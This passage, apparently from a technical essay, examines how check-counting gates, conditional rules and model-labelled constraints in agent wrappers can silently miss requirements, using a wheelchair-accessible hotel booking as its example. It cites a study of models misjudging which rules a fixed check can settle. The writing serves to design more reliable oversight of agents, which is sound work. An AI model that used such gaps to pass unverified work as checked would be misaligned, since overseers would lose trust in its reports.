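Jeon's repaired gate counts the checks that ran, but counting them does not solve this problem. A check that nobody defined is missing from both the expected number and the number that ran, so the gate can still report that eight out of eight checks ran.

A conditional rule can hide an omission in a similar way. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* counts a rule as satisfied when the condition that activates it is false. If only the word "accessible" activates an entrance check, the check would count as satisfied for a user who writes "one of us uses a wheelchair". The report should therefore distinguish a rule that did not apply from one that the work satisfied.

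Even a listed constraint can receive the wrong label. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) collected about 22,000 judgements from four models on whether a fixed check could settle a given rule or the rule needed a judge. It concludes that a system cannot rely on models to make this distinction. If a model wrongly decides that a star rating can settle whether a hotel is accessible, the wrapper will return "pass" instead of "unchecked". Rhodes's method treats agreement among the models only as a reason to test a check. The check must use data that the agent can't alter and give consistent results when the wording changes.

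Blocking by default can cover some omissions if the wrapper can recognise that something is unfamiliar. If the bank's guard had blocked every service without an authorisation rule, the new loan service would have been unusable until someone connected it. Broad rules can help too. Li and colleagues' search always looks for unconfirmed deletions and a few other high-risk actions, even when a skill has no written rule against them. But booking a hotel is a familiar action that the travel agent has permission to take, so the wrapper won't block it unless something in the wrapper connects the wheelchair with the entrance.
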